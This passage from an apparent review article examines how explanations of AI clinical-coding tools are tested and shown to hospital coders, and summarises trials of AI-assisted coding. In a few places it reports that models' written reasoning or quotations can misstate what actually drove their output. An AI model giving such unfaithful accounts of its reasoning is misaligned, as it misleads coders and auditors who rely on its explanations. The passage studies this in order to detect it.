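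A system's instructions can make this check less clear, as KREL's do. KREL instructs GPT-4o not to infer a diagnosis from drugs or laboratory results alone when extracting evidence. At the final step, however, KREL keeps codes that GPT-4o marks as "possible", meaning clinically plausible but less explicit in the note, even though plausibility alone doesn't justify a code.

Asking a model to verify its own codes is a weak substitute for a coder's judgement. In Yock and colleagues' tests, the agents could look up the full official entry for each code before submitting it. They had done so for between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes they submitted. This shows that access to the rules doesn't ensure that a model applies them, although checking a code against the official tables isn't a direct test of a quotation.

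A good quotation can also reveal an error in the reference codes. In one ACI note, a woman sprained her wrist when she hit her arm on a pole while playing tennis. Zhang and colleagues' model quoted both "hitting her arm on a pole" and "playing tennis" and added a code for each. The benchmark listed only the sprain, so both added codes counted as errors, although the guidelines provide for such codes. A coder who saw the quotations could quickly decide whether the codes were correct.

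The third check requires new runs of the model. The tester removes the quoted passage, along with every other statement of the same fact, and sees whether the model still writes the code. Many language models give different output from run to run, so the tester should run each version of the summary repeatedly and count how often the code appears. At 20 runs per code, a discharge summary with 16 codes would need 320 runs, plus those for the unedited version. If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can compare the code's probability across versions, which takes far fewer runs.

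### A true and relevant quotation that the model didn't need

Suppose a language model assigns I48.91 to the invented summary and quotes "Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry" as its evidence. The quotation passes the first two checks because it appears in the record and is sound evidence for the code. A coder would be right to approve the code.

For the third check, a tester runs the model 20 times on each version of the summary:

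| Change to the summary | Runs with I48.91 | Usual quotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 | "Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry" |
| "three days of fever" becomes "four days of fever" | 19 of 20 | The same |
| Telemetry sentence deleted | 19 of 20 | "atrial fibrillation", from the medical history |
| Both mentions of atrial fibrillation deleted | 17 of 20 | "amiodarone 200 mg once daily" |
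| Amiodarone deleted, both mentions kept | 6 of 20 | "Atrial fibrillation monitored on telemetry" |
| Both mentions and amiodarone deleted | 0 of 20 | None |

Deleting only the telemetry sentence shows little about whether the model relied on it, because the medical history still states the diagnosis. With both mentions deleted, the model still assigns the code in 17 of 20 runs, now quoting the drug name as evidence, so it usually doesn't need the original quotation to assign the code.

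In the row without amiodarone, the code appears in only six runs, even though the diagnosis is still there twice. This shows that the model relied mostly on the drug, although the diagnosis it quoted was better evidence. If the code had appeared in 19 runs, either the diagnosis or the drug would have been enough, and the failed check would have shown only that the quoted diagnosis wasn't necessary.

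If a model quotes its evidence before giving a code, a tester can also keep the record unchanged and replace the quotation. For example, the tester can start the model's answer with "Intravenous ceftriaxone for three days" and let the model continue with a code. If the model still writes I48.91 (unspecified atrial fibrillation), the quotation has little influence on the code. If it writes a code for an infection instead, the code follows the quotation. This test works with any model that lets the user supply the beginning of its answer.

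Span-Centric Learning would allow one more test, because it trains the model to code phrases in isolation. A tester could give the model only the text it quoted and check whether it assigns the same code. A match would show only that the quotation is enough to produce the code, much as a good sufficiency score does for a highlight.

### Whether stated reasons match what drives the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Code Like Humans* reports that its code-selection step was more accurate when the models did this. It also warns that the written reasoning doesn't faithfully show how current models decide. It bases this warning on other research and didn't test it on coding.

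One of the papers it cites is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. They put hints about the answer into test questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In most settings, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in only a minority of those cases. In the amiodarone example, too, a cue changes the output and the explanation leaves it out. But the paper's experiment used general questions with planted hints, so its figures can't be applied to discharge summaries.

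A coding version would be simple to run. A tester could add the line "Code on previous claim: I48.91" to summaries of patients without atrial fibrillation and count how often the model adopts the code. When it does, the tester could check whether the model quotes the added line or more plausible clinical evidence, such as a heart-rate reading.

These coding studies did not measure whether the quotations were faithful. Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all compared language models' evidence with human annotations, but none removed a quotation from the record to see whether the code changed.

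Papers also use the word "faithfulness" for other properties, which can obscure this gap. Zhang and colleagues describe MDACE as a benchmark for "evidence faithfulness", although agreement with MDACE's coders measures plausibility. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, use the word to mean that the patient's record supports the model's claims, which the first two checks would cover. Their system predicts risks such as death within a year and doesn't assign codes, but its design is relevant. A small network selects passages and predicts the risk from them, and integrated gradients scores how much each passage contributed. A language model then writes the explanation from the top-scoring passages, and a program checks that every quotation occurs in the record. The attribution method therefore ties the choice of quotations to the prediction, but it has its usual weaknesses. The reasoning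 around the quotations still comes from a language model that didn't make the prediction.

Training doesn't necessarily make a model quote the evidence it used to choose a code. Wang and colleagues used a reward that depends only on how well the final codes match the hospital's. If a model trained this way also wrote quotations, it would get the same reward whether they were accurate or misleading. Span-Centric Learning trains the model to quote the passages that coders marked. A model that relies on amiodarone can learn to quote the diagnosis while still basing its code on the drug.

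## Using explanations when codes are reviewed

Coders who check suggested codes have a few minutes per patient and usually can't rerun the model on an edited record. For them, an explanation is mainly a quick way to find the right lines of the record. How well this works depends on the display as well as the attribution method.

### Showing the evidence to a coder

Attribution methods score tokens, and raw token scores make a poor display. For I48.91 (unspecified atrial fibrillation) in the invented summary, a tool might highlight "fibrillation" twice and the fragment "amiod" once. A coder would be better served by:

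- whole words and phrases, so that "fibrillation" becomes "atrial fibrillation" and "amiod" becomes "amiodarone";
- the full sentence and its section heading, which show whether the doctor ruled the condition out and whether it belongs to the history or the current stay;
- repeated mentions as one entry, such as "atrial fibrillation, 2 mentions", with a link to each;
- a clear notice when no text scores above the threshold.

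In Edin and colleagues' comparison, attention highlighted nothing for about a fifth of the codes, although coders had marked evidence for them. A blank can therefore mean that the method failed, so a notice reading "The tool found no supporting text" is safer than one reading "The record contains no supporting text". A tool that always displays its five best passages avoids blanks, but when none of them contains evidence, the coder has to read through all five, which may be only headings and line breaks, to find that out.

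There is a little evidence about what coders prefer. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed coders who had tried CliniCoCo, their coding system for Chinese hospitals. CliniCoCo uses the doctor's short list of diagnoses and the longer free text, and the coders wanted to see the codes from each source separately. They liked being shown similar past records. They also tended to lower the confidence threshold a little to see more suggestions, perhaps because they didn't fully trust the system or wanted to do less searching.

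A display can also break a code into its parts. *MKE-Coder* describes a system that splits each candidate code into up to four parts (cause, body site, pathology and clinical manifestation) and looks for evidence for each. A coder could then see which part lacks support.

### Finding text and judging the model

If the highlighted sentence states the diagnosis, a coder can approve the code regardless of why the model proposed it. The same highlight is much weaker evidence that the model reasoned well. Dong and colleagues caution that highlighted text mostly shows association rather than causation, and that its usefulness to coders still needs to be studied. Even a hundred sensible highlights would only show a coder that the tool is good at finding relevant text, which doesn't establish that the model relied on that text.

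These two uses can call for different displays. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, advise developers of clinical tools to show users only highly relevant factors that they can act on. This is sensible for a coder in a hurry. But if the tool hides "amiodarone" because a drug name can't support the code, the coder sees only the stated diagnosis and overestimates the model. One solution is to label the filtered display "text that may support this code" and keep the unfiltered scores in a log for whoever audits the model.

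### Trials of AI-assisted coding

Gao and colleagues tested CliniCoCo with nine coders from a hospital in Jiangsu province, who were interns, juniors or seniors. Each coder worked by hand, with a "black-box" version that only suggested codes, or with the full system, which adds a heatmap of attention weights over the text, a slider for the confidence threshold and a panel of similar records. All nine coded the same ten records, which came from a dataset with errors deliberately added to the doctors' lists of diagnoses.

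Coders using either version of the tool took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less time than coding by hand. Precision and recall were higher with the black-box version than by hand, and higher still with the full system. Senior coders reached an F1 of more than 0.93 with the full system, compared with 0.72 by hand. Interns improved the most, by about 0.25 in both precision and recall, but still did worse than the system alone. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the interns' limited coding knowledge.

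The study spread nine coders over three levels of experience and three ways of working, an average of one coder per combination. One careful senior coder in the full-system group could account for much of that group's lead among seniors, so the study is better read as a pilot than as a reliable measurement.

The Easy-ICD trial was larger. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, analysed data from 15 Norwegian and Swedish coders who each coded 20 Swedish notes from a gastrointestinal department. The tool suggested five to seven codes per note. One group coded ten longer notes by hand and then ten shorter ones with the tool, while the other group used the tool first.

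| | Long notes, by hand | Long notes, with tool | Short notes, by hand | Short notes, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 9 (6 Norwegian, 3 Swedish) | 6 (1 Norwegian, 5 Swedish) | 6 (1 Norwegian, 5 Swedish) | 9 (6 Norwegian, 3 Swedish) |
| Median time per note | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Notes coded correctly | 62% | 67% | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds on a long note, or 46% of the median time for coding by hand. It saved no time on short notes, and neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant. They conclude that such tools help most with longer texts.

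The make-up of the groups is another possible explanation. The notes were in Swedish, and most of the coders who did the long notes by hand were Norwegian, while most of those who did them with the tool were Swedish. If Norwegians read Swedish notes a little more slowly, the tool would look better than it is on long notes and worse than it is on short ones, which fits the pattern in the table. Most Scandinavian coders understand both languages, so this could explain part of the two-minute difference but probably not all of it. The significance tests also treated the 300 coded notes as independent, although each coder contributed 20.

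In other trials, such tools improved accuracy, speed or both. Chomutare and colleagues describe an earlier study at a Taiwanese hospital in which a coding tool raised the median F1 from 0.83 to 0.92 but saved hardly any time. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 13-week randomised trial at another hospital in Taiwan, where ten certified coders handled routine discharge summaries by hand or with one of three AI models. The models reduced coding time, while accuracy stayed about the same. *MKE-Coder*, whose system shows evidence with each code, reports gains in both speed and accuracy in a simulated coding task.

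### Whether the explanation or the code helped

None of these coding trials isolates the effect of the explanation. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), the protocol for the Easy-ICD trial, describes an interface that suggests codes and explains them with coloured highlighting. Coders in the comparison condition had neither the suggestions nor the highlights, so any benefit could have come entirely from the suggested codes.

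The CliniCoCo pilot comes closest, because its black-box version showed suggestions without a heatmap. That version also lacked the slider and the similar records, and it seems to have been trained without some of the full system's techniques, so its suggested codes may have differed too. Gao and colleagues' summary of the interviews covers the slider and the similar records but doesn't mention the heatmap.

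The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction plus a highlighted image. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from adding the highlighted image was not statistically significant.

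The same experiment would be easy to set up for coding. Every coder would see the same suggested codes, but the software would show highlights to only a random half of the coders. If the researchers included some codes they knew were wrong, they could measure whether highlights make coders approve correct codes faster, approve wrong ones more often, or both.

### Accepting wrong suggestions

Beckh and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to over-trust or to algorithm aversion, where people reject advice they should have taken. Average accuracy can hide both problems. For example, if a tool corrects ten mistakes the coder would have made in 100 decisions but introduces five new ones, accuracy rises by five points even though the coder has accepted five wrong suggestions.

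The Easy-ICD protocol included a plan to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions. Chomutare and colleagues do not report this analysis, although the trial's software recorded whether coders accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. They published their raw data, so someone could perhaps still do it.

The best-known evidence on over-acceptance is a 2023 study in JAMA by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They showed 457 hospital clinicians short cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others from a systematically biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray.

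Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and even that could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't protect clinicians from the biased model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

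Explanations appear more helpful in a later experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

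Spitzer and colleagues' results on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the few words around it were correct. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Radiologists followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation itself was correct.

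The reasoning format also produced slightly better advice, with 80% of its diagnoses correct compared with 75%. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the formats were all correct or all wrong. However, this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

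These results may not fully apply to coding, because coders can probably judge a model's explanations more easily than the clinicians in the JAMA study could. A coder reads a highlighted sentence and only has to decide whether it meets the coding rules. Interpreting a bright patch on an X-ray takes expertise, and the patch doesn't show which feature in that area affected the model's output.

The risk is greater when the highlight is convincing but the code is wrong. This may be common. Douglas and colleagues found that the highlight covered the code's entire description for 45% of the wrongly proposed codes they examined, although some of those codes may have been right. Coders also have to make many of these decisions quickly, and an American hospital may earn more when they accept an additional diagnosis, as the billing dispute showed. Nobody seems to have measured how often coders approve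 wrong codes with convincing highlights. The clinical studies give good reason to test for this, but they don't show how often it happens.

### What a highlight leaves out

Highlights help a coder review the codes on a model's list, but figures that Gan and colleagues collected suggest that much work remains beyond the list. They compared six coding models by exact match, the share of records for which a model's list of codes is entirely right. No model exceeded 1.1%, while human coders reached 54% in a British study of 50 hospital stays. The comparison with human coders is rough because the records and reference codes differ. But the models' scores imply that almost every list needs at least one correction, and the coder may have to read the whole record to find it.

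Gan and colleagues argue that much coding research measures the wrong things. Studies often test only the 50 most common codes, which make up 34% of the code assignments in MIMIC-III, and no hospital stay in the dataset has all its codes among those 50. Researchers also report the area under the ROC curve, which overstates performance when most codes don't apply to most patients. The coding model PLM-ICD scores above 95% on that measure but below 70% on mean average precision, which gives more weight to wrong suggestions.

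Their eight recommendations follow from problems like these. They ask researchers to stop relying on the top 50 codes alone, report more scores that don't depend on a single threshold, add the area under the precision-recall curve, and use the accuracy measures that hospitals apply to human coders. They also want evaluations to cover the order of the codes, and they want datasets from other kinds of care. They suggest automating only a manageable subset of records and using the MIMIC data to develop tools for suggesting and auditing codes. For tools that assist coders, they recommend user studies that measure trust and satisfaction as well as speed and accuracy.

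Highlights can't explain the order of codes, for example. A tool can perfectly highlight the evidence for every code and still list the codes in the wrong order. Order matters because American rules require coders to list certain underlying diseases before the conditions they cause, and because the main diagnosis usually affects payment the most.

The tool highlights evidence only for the codes it proposes, so missed codes have no highlight. *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*, a 2026 pilot study for rare-disease registries, includes an Italian record that describes a patient with chronic lumbago (lower back pain). The AI system quoted text for the codes it assigned, but assigned none for the back pain. A reviewer who checked only the quotations would have found nothing wrong.

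Running the model after the coder has finished is one way to catch such omissions. Gan and colleagues propose that the model then flag any high-confidence code that the coder left out. The highlight would take the coder straight to the overlooked passage, and the coder would already have formed an independent view of the record. However, an audit that only added codes would raise bills, so it should also flag codes on the coder's list for which it finds no support.

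A model also can't highlight evidence in a document it never received. Dong and colleagues stress that coding should draw on all the relevant documents, while most models read only the discharge summary. The *MKE-Coder* system uses a table of where evidence for each group of codes usually appears. Doctors and coders helped draw it up, and for tuberculosis it lists symptoms, chest examinations and vaccination history. A coding tool could use a similar table to show the coder which relevant documents it hasn't read.

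### Reviewing one suggested code

Suppose a tool suggests I48.91 for the invented summary, with a probability of 0.90. It ranks "amiodarone 200 mg once daily" first and "atrial fibrillation, 2 mentions" second. The hospital's record also contains a cardiology note that the model didn't receive. The coder could proceed as follows:

1. Set the drug aside, since it can't support the code.
2. Open both mentions of atrial fibrillation and read the full sentences. The one about telemetry is sound evidence, so the patient should have a code for atrial fibrillation.
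3. Check whether I48.91 is the right one. It applies only if the record doesn't state the type, so the coder searches the whole record for words such as "paroxysmal", "persistent" and "permanent". The discharge summary has none of them, but the cardiology note says "paroxysmal atrial fibrillation".
4. Check for a conflict. The treating doctor wrote only "atrial fibrillation", which is consistent with the cardiologist's more specific diagnosis. If the two had disagreed, the coder would have queried the treating doctor.
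5. Replace I48.91 with I48.0, the code for paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, and record the cardiology note as the evidence.
6. Look for codes that the tool didn't suggest. The amiodarone entry may support a separate code for long-term use of a medicine.

The highlight helped in the second step, but approving the code because of it would have been a mistake. The coder could reach the right answer without knowing whether the model had relied on the drug. The ranking is still worth reporting to the model's maintainers, who can test whether it depends on the drug name.

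### What an evaluation report should state

A hospital choosing a tool needs to know how its makers tested the explanations. The CLIX-M checklist has 14 items for reporting on explanations in clinical AI, including their purpose, correctness, consistency and limitations. It also asks developers to compare the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions. Brankovic and colleagues call it provisional and designed it for tools that support clinical decisions. For a coding model, a short report should state at least:

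- the model, the records and code version used to train it, and the number of training runs tested;
- the attribution method, and whether it highlights tokens, words or sentences;
- the threshold for highlighting text, how the evaluators chose it, and how many codes had no highlight;
- the faithfulness test, with its formula, what replaced any removed text, and the result for randomly chosen text;
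- the human check, including who judged the highlights, what question they answered, how much context they saw and how often they agreed;
- the results for wrongly proposed codes, separately from those for correct ones;
- the edits tried, the number of records edited, and how often the code changed after each edit and after a harmless edit of similar length.
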